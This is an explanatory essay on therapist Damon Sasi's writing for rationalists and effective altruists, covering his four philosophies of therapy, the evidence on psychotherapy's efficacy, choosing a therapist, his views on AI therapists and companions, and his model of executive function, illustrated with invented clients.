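# Damon Sasi's writing on therapy, emotions and mental health for rationalists

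## Who Damon Sasi is and whom he writes for

Damon Sasi (full surname Pourtahmaseb-Sasi) is an American therapist, novelist and teacher who publishes online as Daystar Eld. He is licensed in Florida as a marriage and family therapist, a profession whose training treats a person's troubles as part of their relationships. Many of his clients are rationalists or effective altruists, two overlapping groups whose members tend to think hard about their own thinking. He writes mostly for the same people. His subjects include what therapy does, why people fail to do what they mean to do, and how to live with large fears, such as the fear that advanced AI will end in catastrophe.

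In *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences* (2024), written under the name Daystar Eld, Sasi said that as of that November he had been a therapist for 13 years and had worked with rationalist and effective altruist clients for 5 of them. He also reported 7 years of teaching and directing at over 20 rationality camps and workshops. He therefore began practicing in about 2011 and treated other kinds of people for some eight years before he started working with these two communities in about 2019, so he can compare rationalists with other clients.

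### From fan fiction to rationality camps

Sasi came to the rationalists through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he found around 2011. This long work of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Harry studies magic as a scientist would, brought many readers into the community. Sasi had finished a book of his own and was looking at editors for it, but he no longer thought it was good enough. He dropped it and started *Pokémon: The Origin of Species*, a serial set in the world of the video games. He published a chapter nearly every month for more than a decade. The pace has since slowed, and he estimates that about 20 chapters remain.

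Readers call this kind of writing rational fiction. Sasi defines it as fiction in which the world follows its own rules and the characters act on their own motives. Characters can make mistakes, but the mistakes have to come from their emotional makeup, incentives and history, not from the needs of the plot. Rationalist fiction adds a protagonist who reasons well enough for readers to learn from their reasoning. Sasi's definition of rational fiction carries over into his psychology with little change. For example, he teaches a class called Emotions Make Sense.

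The serial also led to his teaching work. In 2017 a reader emailed to ask whether he would teach the same material at camps. He started with a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that teaches reasoning techniques, and then joined the staff of two summer camps, ESPR and SPARC. Sasi describes the usual format in *Principles and Generators of a Rationality Dojo*, which he wrote after the summer of 2025. A camp lasts about ten days. The morning classes cover subjects from statistics and information theory to techniques for resolving disagreements, and Sasi teaches his own on emotions and the philosophy of therapy. Afternoons are free for activities that participants and staff organise, such as improv or a puzzle hunt, and there may be karaoke at the end of the evening.

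From 2023 to 2025 he directed his own programme, the Wandering Applied Rationality Program (WARP), with help from ESPR and SPARC staff. *ASPR & WARP*, published in October 2023 by FABRIC, the team formerly known as ESPR, invited applications for the following spring's session. The session ran in Oxford from 29 March to 8 April 2024 and was free for the students it accepted, who were aged 16 to 19. So a good part of Sasi's teaching experience is with bright teenagers who applied to spend their holidays at a rationality programme.

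For 2025 he changed WARP into a "dojo", a longer version of two short workshops from the year before. He complained that people left ordinary workshops understanding a technique in the abstract but never applied it. The dojo spent two days on each of four habits of mind that he calls generators: testing beliefs for oneself, taking wordless impressions seriously, staying off autopilot, and accepting responsibility. Participants drilled small actions for each, starting with paraphrasing. Throughout the day Sasi picked people at random to restate what a speaker had just said, and the speaker then corrected the restatement. He counts this as an empirical test, since a failed paraphrase reveals a false belief about what the other person meant. Therapists learn nearly the same technique as reflective listening.

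### The two communities

The rationalist community is the people around the website LessWrong and related groups who try to improve how they reason and make decisions. Sasi defines rationality as holding as few false beliefs as possible and acting so as to meet one's goals as fully as possible. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Its members may give away much of their income or choose a career for the good it would do. Many people belong to both groups, and both groups take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. Sasi does too, and thinks humanity is unprepared for AI more intelligent than people.

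Rationalists already read a great deal about minds, including about therapy. LessWrong's *Therapy* page lists nearly fifty posts, the earliest a 2010 piece on whether cognitive therapy encourages bias. Sasi thinks clever, introspective clients can do much of the ordinary processing alone and need something more advanced from a professional.

Sasi thinks his rationalist readers can miss things that are hard to put into words. In *Principles and Generators of a Rationality Dojo*, he describes the common mistake of assuming that knowledge nobody can state clearly isn't real knowledge. He has some sympathy for this assumption because it is a decent defence against con artists. But a person who holds it will discount unease, taste and confusion, all of which carry information. Where being rational gives people status, a partner or parent can also use the word "irrational" to shame someone out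 of a wish, and Sasi has met many people who had this done to them.

Lynette Bye, a coach in the effective altruism community, describes a further difficulty specific to its members in *Resources On Mental Health And Finding A Therapist*, a guide first published on her blog in February 2021. Some feel guilty about setting personal boundaries or worry that they are not clever enough to make a difference. Others believe their work is good but never good enough to count. A therapist unfamiliar with the idea that money spent on an evening out could have bought someone a malaria net might treat these feelings as ordinary low self-esteem and miss the reasoning that sustains them.

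It is hard to say how common mental health problems are in these groups. Bye reports that 71% of respondents to an EA survey had, or suspected they had, a mental health condition, compared with the usual figure of 20% for American adults. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the national one covers a single year and leaves out attention deficit disorder (ADHD), which accounts for some 10 points of the gap. People with mental health problems were also probably more likely to answer a survey about them. When Bye checked the answers of 20 people who had applied for her coaching, about half reported a condition, or two thirds with mild cases included. These figures show a good deal of demand for help, but they do not show that effective altruists have worse mental health than other people.

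### His therapy practice

Bye's guide named two therapists who worked mainly with effective altruists, Ewelina Tur and Sasi. In her November 2022 revision of *Resources on mental health and finding a therapist*, she no longer named individuals and pointed readers to the EA Mental Health Navigator, a database she had helped set up. She kept her link to Sasi's advice on spotting a bad therapist. Since the last WARP, Sasi has kept seeing clients while writing and planning new workshops.

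*Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, LMFT*, his profile on BetterHelp, a commercial platform that matches clients with therapists online, gives the fullest statement of his terms. He offers help with problems including grief, addiction and depression, and lists relationship difficulties, self-insight and self-esteem first among the things he knows best. The profile gives no price and doesn't mention rationalists or effective altruists. He is licensed in Florida. American states license therapists separately, so his licence does not ordinarily entitle him to treat someone in California, where many rationalists live. The profile's one client review, from July 2021, is warm, but the client wrote it after two weeks, and BetterHelp presents it as one of a few chosen from many positive reviews. Bye had heard that short calls and a weaker selection made the platform a poor substitute for finding a therapist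 directly, but this is hearsay about the company and not evidence about Sasi's skill.

He calls his model of therapy "non-hierarchical". The therapist brings education and experience, and the client is the expert on their own life and on what has and has not worked in it. He writes that, whatever the method, growth depends most on the client wanting to change and trusting the therapist. He assumes that everyone who comes to him wants to change, and he works on building their trust. He aims to give clients tools for problems they have not faced yet, so that they can stop coming. One of his rules for the 2025 dojo, that it had no masters, reflects the same attitude.

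Not everyone in EA wants a therapist who knows the movement from inside. Some say they mainly need someone who listens well and helps them work through a problem. Others have deliberately chosen therapists outside EA because they can look at their feelings more honestly there. Both views are reasonable. With a therapist who shares their background, clients don't have to spend the first sessions explaining existential risk, but the movement's assumptions can also go unexamined. In a small community, therapist and client are also more likely to have friends in common.

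### The methods he draws on

A modality is a structured method of therapy, with its own interventions and its own theory of how people change. Sasi works mainly from systemic modalities, which focus on the relationships around a person, and existential ones, which deal with meaning, freedom and death. He also borrows from several others, some of which come up repeatedly in his writing.

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) works on the ways thoughts, feelings and behaviour reinforce each other. Someone who makes a mistake at work may think "I'm useless", feel dread, and avoid the next task, which then goes badly and seems to confirm the thought. A CBT therapist would have the client write the thought down, list the evidence for and against it, and perhaps try a small version of the dreaded task to see what happens. CBT appeals readily to rationalists because it involves checking beliefs against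 reality.

Internal Family Systems (IFS) treats the mind as a set of parts with their own fears and aims. For example, one part might want to send a job application while another keeps putting it off because it expects a rejection and wants to prevent the hurt. The therapist helps the client find out what the second part fears before anyone tries to overrule it. Sasi lists IFS alongside CBT among the evidence-based therapies he uses, though far more trials have tested CBT.

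Focusing is Eugene Gendlin's technique of attending to a vague bodily feeling until its meaning becomes clear. Sasi considers it the most powerful tool he has found for putting wordless knowledge into words, and he teaches it to clients and at camps. A person notices the feeling, looks for a word or image that fits it, checks possible explanations against it, and then works out what the answer means for the situation. In *Principles and Generators of a Rationality Dojo*, he describes a meeting where everyone likes a plan but one person's stomach is fluttering. After a few wrong guesses, the person realizes that the plan relies on suppliers being flexible, which in their experience suppliers are not. The person's shoulders then tighten at the thought of speaking up, because they fear making a colleague look bad.

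One worry is that people judge an explanation of a feeling by the feeling itself, so they might accept one that is merely plausible. Sasi concedes that such impressions are often wrong or overconfident. In the meeting, somebody can check the explanation by calling the suppliers, but an explanation of why someone dreads their father's phone calls is much harder to check.

Executive function is the set of mental abilities a person uses to plan, start and finish a deliberate action, and executive dysfunction is the failure of those abilities. Executive function matters in every kind of therapy because most methods require the client to do something between sessions. When CBT worksheets didn't work for Bye's coaching clients, it was usually because the clients didn't fill them in consistently. Sasi explains such failures with a model called Procedural Executive Function (PEF), in which he breaks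 an action into steps to find the one where the person gets stuck.

### His writings and the evidence behind them

His main texts that bear on mental health, with the serial that brought him his readers, are these:

- *Pokémon: The Origin of Species* (from about 2013): the serial novel, still unfinished.
- *Philosophy of Therapy* (10 October 2020): an essay on four philosophies of therapy, which by LessWrong's count drew 123 points from readers' votes and 28 comments.
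- *The Bad Therapist* (no later than November 2022): warning signs for people choosing a therapist.
- *You are not too "irrational" to know your preferences* (26 November 2024): a defence of people's wants against those who call them irrational.
- *Principles and Generators of a Rationality Dojo* (after WARP 2025): the opening of a planned series on how to teach rationality.

His work also includes posts on PEF, burnout, how people learn about romance, and psychosis linked to chatbots. He has the skeleton of a book, *When to Think and When to Feel*, on what emotion and reasoning are each good for.

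Sasi has written articles on psychological research, but these essays rest mainly on what he has seen in therapy sessions and at camps, as he says openly. The essay on preferences begins with an "epistemic status", a note in which rationalist writers customarily state how sure they are and why. Sasi lists his years of work, then says he is "extremely confident of the core points" and has used them to help many people. He doesn't say how many people he failed to help or compare the results with those of clients who got different advice.

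This is partly a matter of principle for him. He considers expert consensus a good starting point that is often wrong, and he believes that nothing others tell us is more trustworthy than what we have tested ourselves. Testing things ourselves is sound advice for choosing a pillow, but it works less well for therapy, because people usually seek help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel somewhat better a few months later whatever they did. A client who improves after trying a technique has learned something, but can't tell from that alone how much the technique helped, and the therapist can't tell much better.

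## What therapy does and when it fails

Sasi's fullest account of therapy is *Philosophy of Therapy* (2020), which he posted to LessWrong as DaystarEld. He describes the therapist's job as helping people get unstuck, whether from a recurring mood, a harmful pattern with another person, or a habit they can't break. He thinks people should try friends, family and self-help books first, because these are enough for most troubles, and see a therapist about the rest.

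Many of Sasi's clients have found a problem easier to handle after changing its frame, his word for how a person describes a problem to themselves. People can do some of this without a therapist, so he sets out the frames that therapists use.

### Four philosophies

Sasi sorts all therapy into four philosophies, according to whether the therapist focuses mainly on the client's past, future, present or surroundings. He says he more or less made the scheme up.

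Psychoanalytic therapists look to the past. Freud believed that early experiences cause later troubles, and that a patient who identified those experiences would feel a release, or catharsis, that began the healing. Sasi, who admits to a bias here, sees Freud as a philosopher who had some useful ideas but never tried to find out which were false. He thinks catharsis alone rarely cures anyone, though he grants that people can learn something about a present problem by going over their childhood. After a colleague objected to an early draft, he added that some modern psychoanalytic treatments have decent evidence behind them.

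Behaviourists try to change what the client does, and they don't need to know why the problem began. A therapist treating a fear of dogs might teach the client to relax, then show them a photograph of a dog, then a quiet dog at the far end of a room. Therapists can also reward the behaviour they want to see more of, which Sasi says often helps children with developmental difficulties. He thinks behaviourism works for problems such as phobias but is less useful when the reason for the problem matters to the client.

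Existential therapists ask what a person feels and needs now, and how those needs conflict. This is Sasi's favourite of the four, and he thinks it suits the widest range of problems. He also places Focusing here, along with the idea that clients are the experts on their own lives. He suggests recognising the attitude by how a therapist responds when a client disagrees. Some therapists call the client "resistant", while an existential therapist assumes the client wants to get better and has a reason for disagreeing.

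Systemic therapists look at the people around the client. In the 1950s, as Sasi tells it, spouses in a failing marriage saw separate counsellors, who compared notes. Don Jackson and some colleagues wanted to see both spouses together. Their clinic refused, so they left and founded the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto. In the systemic view, each person's behaviour is both a response to the other's and a cause of it. For example, a husband withdraws because his wife criticises him, and she criticises him because he withdraws. The therapist can try to interrupt this loop at any point without deciding which spouse is the sick one. Sasi values this approach most when a problem involves several people and some of them don't want to change.

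He describes three modalities he often uses, each as a mixture of two philosophies. CBT is behaviourist and existential because it deals with what clients do and what they think and feel as they do it. Solution-focused therapy is systemic and behaviourist. Clients identify their own strengths and the people who can help, then look for ways to get those people to reinforce better habits. Narrative therapy is systemic and existential. Clients tell the story of their life, pick out the parts that came from family or culture, and consider how the story makes them feel.

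None of the three includes psychoanalysis, which is consistent with his bias. The scheme also doesn't reflect the history of therapy well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychotherapy* (2026) traces CBT partly to theories of conditioning and social learning, and CBT worksheets draw very little on Kierkegaard. But the scheme gives newcomers a rough idea of what a session will involve. One reader, PatrickDFarley, said that people who say therapy wouldn't help them probably have one or two modalities in mind, and may be right about those.

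### Marge and the model trains

Sasi illustrates the four philosophies with an invented client, Marge, who is 55 and comes to her first session because her husband has become obsessed with model trains. He spends hundreds of dollars a month on them. After work he goes down to the basement, comes up for ten minutes to eat dinner, and then goes back to his trains for another six hours.

Sasi asks about the husband and finds little wrong with him. The couple can afford the trains. He sleeps, eats, works, sees his friends now and then and sometimes wants sex. He has put off a holiday so that they can be near their first grandchild, although Marge has noticed that there is a train convention nearby at about the same time. Sasi would not tell her in a first session that her husband just likes trains, because that would dismiss what she is going through. He warns against pathologising, which means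 treating unusual behaviour as an illness when nobody is suffering. In this marriage Marge is the one suffering, and she and her husband barely talk any more.

| Philosophy | What the problem becomes | What the therapist might do |
|---|---|---|
| Psychoanalytic | An old hurt that the trains have reopened | Ask whether her father was lost in his work or a hobby, or whether older siblings left her out of their games |
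| Behaviourist | The bad feelings she now associates with the trains | Help her connect the hobby with pleasant experiences of her own (rewarding and punishing her husband without his agreement would be manipulative) |
| Existential | Needs of hers that nobody is meeting | Explore what she feels when she pictures him in the basement, then help her revise her expectations or meet those needs in other ways |
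| Systemic | A pattern that the couple keep going together | Ask what changed when the children left home, how she tells him what she wants, and whether she unknowingly encourages him to stay downstairs |

All four accounts sound plausible, which is a reason for caution. A patient who accepts an explanation and then feels better has not shown that the explanation is true, because the patient and therapist's shared belief in the treatment may have caused the improvement. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum made this argument against Freud, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends it to every kind of therapy. The psychoanalyst Stephen Mitchell asked only that an interpretation be useful and enriching. He compared therapy to writing history, where several different accounts of one period can all be adequate.

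Sasi's view here is close to Mitchell's. He compares the philosophies to maps, and says that even a map he knows to be literally wrong can be worth having. This sits slightly awkwardly with his definition of rationality, which includes having few false beliefs, since a false story about her father might make Marge feel much better. The systemic account is easier to test, because she can ask her husband to have dinner with her on Thursdays and see what happens.

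### Whether a friend would do as well

In the top-scoring comment on *Philosophy of Therapy*, a reader called remizidae wrote that there is little evidence that talk therapy works better than support from a friend, relative or other trusted person. Remizidae had tried a lot of therapy without success, and added that most depression lifts within six months with or without treatment.

Sasi asked for the study behind this claim and got no answer, but he agreed that talking to friends is enough for most of what troubles people. He was also willing to believe that therapy in general had not done much for most of those who tried it. He argued that "therapy" covers too many different practices to judge as one thing, and that a client who knows what to look for can get better results than average. Another reader, maia, pointed out that friends may be busy the week someone needs them, whereas a paid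 therapist will be available. A third, romeostevensit, recommended that pairs of friends counsel each other, with one meeting a week for each person's problems.

Therapy helps people on average. *Efficacy of psychotherapies for mental disorders* (Cuijpers, 2026) reports substantial and lasting reductions in symptoms, based on more than 1,000 randomised trials. Estimates of the difference between treated and untreated groups range from 0.2 or 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. At the low end, the average treated person finishes better off than about 60% of the untreated group, and at the high end, better off than about 76%.

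This doesn't settle the argument with remizidae, because many trials compare therapy with a waiting list, which doesn't give people anyone to listen to them. The choice of comparison can make a large difference. *The Efficacy of Experiential Dynamic Therapies* (Lilliengren, Mechler and colleagues, 2025) pooled 57 trials of short treatments in which clients work through strong emotions during the session. These treatments had an advantage of 0.96 standard deviations over inactive comparisons, but their advantage over active ones just after treatment was 0.17, small enough to be due to chance.

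In the famous experiment closest to remizidae's claim, Strupp and Hadley (1979) compared professional therapists with college professors who had no training in therapy. The clients, male students who were mostly depressed or anxious, did about equally well with either. Strupp later concluded only that professors can be effective therapists "under special circumstances". A professor who sees a student to help him is also not quite like a friend, who has his own troubles and may know the student's girlfriend. The result is stronger evidence against the value of professional training than against therapy.

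Sasi says therapy is for problems that nothing else has solved, but the evidence that it helps with such problems is modest. *Effectiveness of Psychological Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression in Adults*, a 2025 meta-analysis, covered people whom at least two courses of medication or therapy had not helped. Therapy reduced their symptoms by 0.49 standard deviations more than the comparison conditions did. That is above one proposed minimum for a difference that matters to patients (0.24) and just below another (0.5).

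Therapy looks better when researchers follow patients for longer. According to *Enduring effects of psychotherapy, antidepressants and their combination for depression*, a 2024 meta-analysis, patients who had psychotherapy were 42% less likely to relapse than patients who had only medication. This fits Sasi's aim of giving clients tools they can use later, though the patients may have stayed well for other reasons.

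### The dodo bird verdict

The essayist Gwern replied to remizidae that this objection was better known as the dodo bird verdict. Another reader, Elizabeth, corrected him. The verdict is that all established therapies work about equally well, which could be true even if they were all far better than a chat with a friend. The name comes from the Dodo in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who announces after a race that everybody has won. The psychologist Saul Rosenzweig used the line in 1936 to suggest that therapies succeed because of what they have in common, such as the patient's belief that they will work.

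A reader called philip_b asked Sasi why anyone should believe the theories behind different therapies if they contradict each other and the therapies all work. Sasi replied that the Dodo bird verdict, which holds that therapies work about equally well, has less support than people think. He pointed to a study linked in his essay as evidence that one modality could do better than others. But as he describes it in the essay, transference-focused psychotherapy, a modern psychoanalytic treatment, seems "at least as effective" as other standard treatments, which is consistent with the verdict.

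Research since then has mostly supported the verdict. Cuijpers finds no evidence that CBT is more effective than other therapies for most disorders, although researchers have tested it the most. *Psychotherapy Works*, a 2024 review, reports small to negligible differences when trials compare two serious therapies directly. It also describes an analysis of 25 long-term comparisons between psychodynamic therapies, which developed from Freud's, and other kinds. Neither group of patients improved more than the other after treatment ended. *Psychodynamic treatments taking an embodied perspective and their effect on depressive symptomatology*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that psychodynamic therapies that attend to the body worked about as well as CBT for depression, though this comparison used only four trials with 592 people. Some researchers still hold that cognitive and behavioural methods are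 superior. This disagreement is hard to settle because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trials tend to favour whichever therapy the researchers prefer.

Sasi's better reply is to accept that the averages are equal but deny that they mean much. He sees one client do very well with CBT, while another makes no progress with it but takes to IFS immediately. Suppose half of all clients improve by 10 points with CBT and 4 with IFS, and the other half do the reverse. In a trial, both therapies would average 7 points and look equally effective. But a therapist who could tell the two kinds of client apart could give each the therapy that suits them, and everyone would improve by 10 points.

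So his view depends on whether therapists can tell them apart. Project MATCH, an American trial of the 1990s, assigned more than 1,700 people with alcohol problems to one of three treatments and tested many predictions about which patients would do best with which treatment. Almost all the predictions failed. The trial covered only one kind of problem, but Cuijpers still lists personalised treatment among the innovations in development. Nobody has shown that a therapist who listens to Marge for an hour can tell which of the four approaches she needs, and Sasi's advice to "stay curious" suggests he wouldn't trust a first guess either.

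### Bad therapists and how to avoid them

Sasi thinks good therapists are rare. By the end of his graduate programme, he hoped that half his classmates would never get a licence, though he found most of the colleagues he later worked with in clinics quite good in some ways. He thinks a good therapist can either help with a wide range of problems or recognise which ones to leave to others. A therapist may be excellent with grief and addiction but hopeless with social anxiety, and never find out.

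Therapists may not find out when they fail to help a client, because therapy gives them so little feedback. A client who isn't getting better often just stops coming, and the therapist can put this down to money or a busy month. Scott D. Miller promotes feedback-informed treatment, in which the therapist regularly asks clients how they are doing and whether the sessions are useful. He recalls his surprise when the Norwegian researcher Jørgen Flor found that most therapists had trouble remembering any clients they had not helped. The psychologist Daryl Chow argues in the podcast episode *Why Experience Alone Doesn't Make Better Therapists* that therapists often stop improving despite years of practice, though other researchers find that experience helps somewhat.

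Sasi likes CBT and regards it as among the most straightforward therapies with good evidence, but he has seen therapists do it very badly. He discussed how in Any Thoughts On's podcast episode *Great Therapists v. Great Coaches* (2023), where he and the host also questioned whether expensive therapists are better. His account of his own sessions suggests what he would prefer. If a client hasn't done an exercise, he proposes trying again next week. If it happens a second time, he wants to know what got in the way, and may try something else.

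Sasi stresses rapport above all, and says that without it the choice of method probably doesn't matter. Researchers broadly agree that clients tend to do better when they trust their therapist and feel they are working together, and the differences between individual therapists may be larger than those between methods. But cause and effect are harder to separate than Sasi allows, since a client who is already improving has good reason to like the therapist.

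For someone choosing a therapist, the person therefore matters more than the label on the website. Cleveland Clinic suggests asking whether the therapist has a licence, has treated similar problems, and can explain how the client might get better. On Sasi's account, it is also worth asking which problems they refer to somebody else and how they would notice that the therapy wasn't working. A client can learn a lot by disagreeing with the therapist in the first few sessions. Someone who has given therapy a fair try and feels no better should consider a different therapist before giving up.

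Sasi believes most people would benefit from a good therapist, but he wrote in 2020 that he no longer recommends therapy to anyone unless he can tell them what to expect and how to spot a good practitioner. These views are consistent if good therapists are as scarce as he thinks, but he may underestimate the others. He hears about other therapists largely from clients who have left them, and people whose therapy went well have no reason to see him. In trials, ordinary clients benefit on average without guidance on choosing a therapist, although the therapists in trials often get more supervision than those in private practice. For a person with severe depression, waiting for the right guidance could be worse than starting with an adequate therapist.

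### AI therapists and AI companions

Sasi has no objection in principle to an AI therapist. He thinks it could be great if developers make a good one and the relationship stays professional, though he wonders whether clients are better off with a therapist who isn't available at every hour. He is much more worried about AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. He compares them to gambling and drugs because they offer a large reward, the feeling that somebody cares, for almost no effort. He expects them to keep users from finding that feeling with people. The company that owns a companion can also change it at any time. A therapist, by contrast, should want the client to make friends and stop needing therapy.

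Sasi puts rapport above method, so his optimism about AI therapists depends on whether a client can have rapport with software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that researchers disagree about this. Newman and Hayes argue that people may have feelings about a phone or a computer but it has none about them, so there is no relationship. But if the client's own trust is what helps, a program that feels nothing might still earn it. Sasi's prediction about AI companions would be hard to check just by looking at who uses them, because people who are already isolated may be the most likely to want one. He would see nothing inherently wrong with such a relationship if the AI were conscious and could take a real part in it, but he doubts that anyone will ever have a clear sign of that.

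## Why people fail to do what they mean to do

Someone who has meant to answer an email for five weeks will usually blame a lack of motivation or willpower, which leaves them with nothing to do except try harder. Sasi wrote his sequence *Procedural Executive Function* to help such people find the step that blocks them. He thinks the question of whether somebody "has" executive dysfunction is badly posed, because a person who struggles with coursework may work on their own projects without trouble. He asks instead when they get stuck and which function blocks them.

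Sasi works with eight executive functions: planning and prioritising (counted as one), task initiation, self-monitoring, impulse control, emotional control, organisation, working memory and flexible thinking. The list is a common one. *Executive Functioning* (2024), a handout from the charity Family Action, has the same eight. Sasi's own contribution is to put them in a rough order and to ask first whether the person really wants to do the thing. His central claim is that people most often get stuck when the next step is hard to imagine, painful, or both.

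In an invented example, Nadia's former supervisor wrote to her five weeks ago to ask how her half of their joint paper was coming along. Nadia has barely worked on it and hasn't replied.

### Deciding and starting

An action begins with what Sasi calls a notion, an involuntary and usually vague thought that one could or should do something. For example, Nadia might think "I should write back to him" while washing up. She may forget the notion within seconds. If the task were easier, such as getting a drink, she might start doing it before she noticed. Or she may start to imagine writing the reply. If she notices that she is imagining it and deliberately continues, executive function has begun, because Sasi applies the term only to intentional acts.

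He puts planning and prioritising together because people have to decide whether to do something before they decide how. He tells them to look for what feels "alive", which can mean fun or can mean compelling but frightening. Doing something that doesn't feel alive is like moving a car that is short of petrol: the less there is in the tank, the more you have to push. This is why he separates wants from "shoulds", the demands people feel pressure to meet, many of which they wouldn't endorse if they thought about them. He also says people use the same words for four different things:

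- wanting to do X;
- wanting X done, but not wanting to do it;
- wanting to be the sort of person who does X, or can;
- wanting other people to see them as that sort of person.

Nadia might say "I want to write this paper" and mean any of the four. If she only wants the paper to exist, she could hand over her data and let her supervisor write it. If she mainly wants people to think of her as an academic, the honest reply may be that she is pulling out. Sasi adds that people find it easier to stop berating themselves once they realise they never wanted to do the thing.

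Suppose Nadia does want to write the email. According to Sasi, whether she starts depends on a largely automatic comparison between the evidence that the task will get her something she wants and the evidence of its risks and downsides. He takes this idea from an article by Scott Young on ACT-R, a theory of how the mind selects actions. Nadia can picture her supervisor's irritation in detail but has hardly pictured the relief of having replied, so the comparison favors not writing.

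Sasi's main remedy is to let thoughts finish. People flinch from an unpleasant thought before it ends, so they never reach the reasons for acting that come with it. Writing the thought down, telling a friend or using Focusing gives it time to finish. He also suggests imagining the hour after the task is over. When he recommends smaller steps, he wants each one to have some reward of its own. Standing up feels good after a long time on the sofa, so Nadia could make that her first goal and leave the email until she is on her feet.

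Having company helps too, and Sasi thinks this is partly because people feel safer around someone they trust. He distinguishes this from the social pressure of an accountability partner, which puts many people off. He also lists some "cheats", including music, a favourite object and the winning streaks that apps display, and he calls them cheats because he can't explain why they work. He concedes that all this advice is circular, because making a task look more attractive is itself a task that somebody has to start.

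### Noticing and managing feelings

Nadia opens her inbox. A friend's message pops up with a link to Reddit, and she clicks on it.

Self-monitoring is the ability to notice what one is doing long enough to ask whether one wants to be doing it. Sasi illustrates a scale of self-monitoring with a similar case, in which a student called Alice is writing an essay. With very high self-monitoring, she notices as soon as the message draws her attention. With high self-monitoring, she notices while the page loads, and with a moderate amount, she is already reading the comments. At the bottom of the scale, she remembers the essay an hour later. The scale doesn't measure what she decides once she notices, so her self-monitoring has still worked if she thinks about it and chooses Reddit.

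He distinguishes "dynamic" self-monitoring, which means checking in with oneself when switching activities, from "frequent" self-monitoring, which means checking in every so often regardless of activity. Nadia might be good at the first but bad at the second. She could knowingly allow herself ten minutes of Reddit, then read for an hour because no change of activity prompted her to check in.

Sasi thinks more self-monitoring is generally better, and most people in his informal surveys wanted more of it. Those who wanted less tended to describe the experience as anxious or disembodying. He says self-monitoring can improve with practice. He used to have one or two moments of it on a bad day and three to five on a good one, and now has one or two dozen a day. He recommends practicing with meditation or reminders such as a soft chime, a small mirror or a picture of a lake. Each check should feel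 like a calm question about what one is doing and why, because if Nadia hears "what's wrong with me?" every time, she has a good reason to stop checking.

Impulse control is the ability to decide whether to act on an impulse one has noticed. Sasi doesn't want people to block every impulse, because an impulsive sip of water does no harm and much writing is impulsive. Someone with moderate impulse control may stop to think only about the impulses they are watching for, such as opening Reddit or eating a snack. An impulse that keeps coming back after a person has decided not to act on it usually has a stronger feeling behind it, which leads Sasi to emotional control.

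Sasi dislikes the name because it suggests overpowering feelings. He uses it to mean being aware of feelings and accepting them, then choosing which to act on. He thinks nearly all action starts from a feeling, and that reasoning helps people choose between feelings. He points to people with anhedonia, who have lost the ability to enjoy things. They may still act out of guilt or frustration, but if their feelings are dulled enough, even choosing what to eat becomes hard.

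When her friend's message arrives, Nadia might feel strong dread about her supervisor, moderate curiosity about the link, mild interest in the paper and some thirst. With very little emotional control, she would follow the strongest feeling, or freeze if two were about equal. With moderate control, she could weigh the pros and cons of each option, or set a 25-minute timer to strengthen her desire to work. With a lot of control, she would already know roughly how this conflict tends to go, and she might use IFS to ask the dreading part of herself what it expects to happen.

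Every option then goes through a small version of the whole process. Nadia imagines where each one leads, which strengthens or weakens the feeling behind it. If she remembers that her supervisor has often been late himself, she may feel less dread. Brooding on disasters can also change the feeling, but Sasi mentions this as a possible method and doesn't recommend it.

Sasi thinks emotions exist for good reasons, although they can still be wrong about the situation. He suggests that people who bully themselves pick something they have been criticising themselves for and imagine a close friend or a child with the same problem. They then write themselves a short message in the words they would use with that person.

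Some people get things done by suppressing their feelings or frightening themselves. Sasi calls this the dark side of emotional control and thinks people usually learn it young, in coercive or competitive surroundings. It can work for a while, but he says it tends to bring diminishing returns or burnout. The people he has seen stay productive for years spend most of their time on things they find enjoyable, meaningful or necessary. He still sees a use for discipline, which can mean trusting an earlier judgement about where an action leads rather than reconsidering it every morning.

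### Keeping going

Nadia starts her reply but can't remember how much of the paper is missing, and within a minute she is back on Reddit. Sasi would say that Reddit filled a vacuum this time rather than interrupting her. A vacuum opens when a person doesn't know what to do next or expects to dislike it. He suspects that more distractions begin this way than as interruptions.

Organisation is meant to keep those moments rare. If Nadia's task is "sort out the paper", she has to guess what to do next, so it helps to write "open the draft, list the missing sections, propose a date" instead. Sasi suggests writing down the steps, clearing the desk of anything that reliably catches one's attention, using timers, and keeping a list of people to ask when stuck. He doesn't insist on tidiness for its own sake, and has no objection to a room full of lava lamps if the person works well in it.

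He compares working memory to a pair of hands building with Lego pieces taken from a tub of old knowledge and a conveyor belt of new impressions. The hands can hold only a few pieces at once, usually estimated at about four. Nadia is trying to hold the state of the draft, the wording of an apology and her plans for next month, and each time she picks up one she drops another, so it helps to write them down.

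Flexible thinking is finding another way when the first one fails. Nadia, who is stuck on the apology, could phone instead. Sasi mentions Edward de Bono's "six thinking hats", in which people look at a problem from six set angles in turn, and TRIZ, a Soviet engineer's method of restating a particular problem as a general one. His own four philosophies of therapy can serve the same purpose. He doesn't know how well the hats work compared with other methods, and mostly advises trying many things that take little effort.

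Sasi used the model to finish writing the sequence after he had lost the funding and his original reason for writing it. When he had planned to write and didn't, he went through the model's list to see what had stopped him. If he couldn't word a passage, he skipped it or thought about whom to ask for feedback. When the research papers bored him, he looked for another way to learn about the subject. The part on working memory took the longest because he couldn't find an encouraging answer, and he eventually decided to say so. He reports little shame or anxiety about any of this, so his obstacles all came from not knowing what to do next. His example is therefore a fair demonstration of the advice on organisation and flexible thinking, but not of the advice on painful feelings, which he hardly needed.

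### Off Road

The model came out of Off Road, a project for effective altruists who were struggling at university. Gavin Leech started it because he kept meeting them, and he knew nine who either had lasting mental health problems they linked to university or were thinking of dropping out. He suspected that executive dysfunction was the main neglected cause, apart from familiar conditions such as anxiety and depression. According to the EA Infrastructure Fund's *September-December 2021* report, he received $4,000 to run a survey with the help of a professional psychotherapist. The psychotherapist was Sasi, who took on the job of working out what executive dysfunction was.

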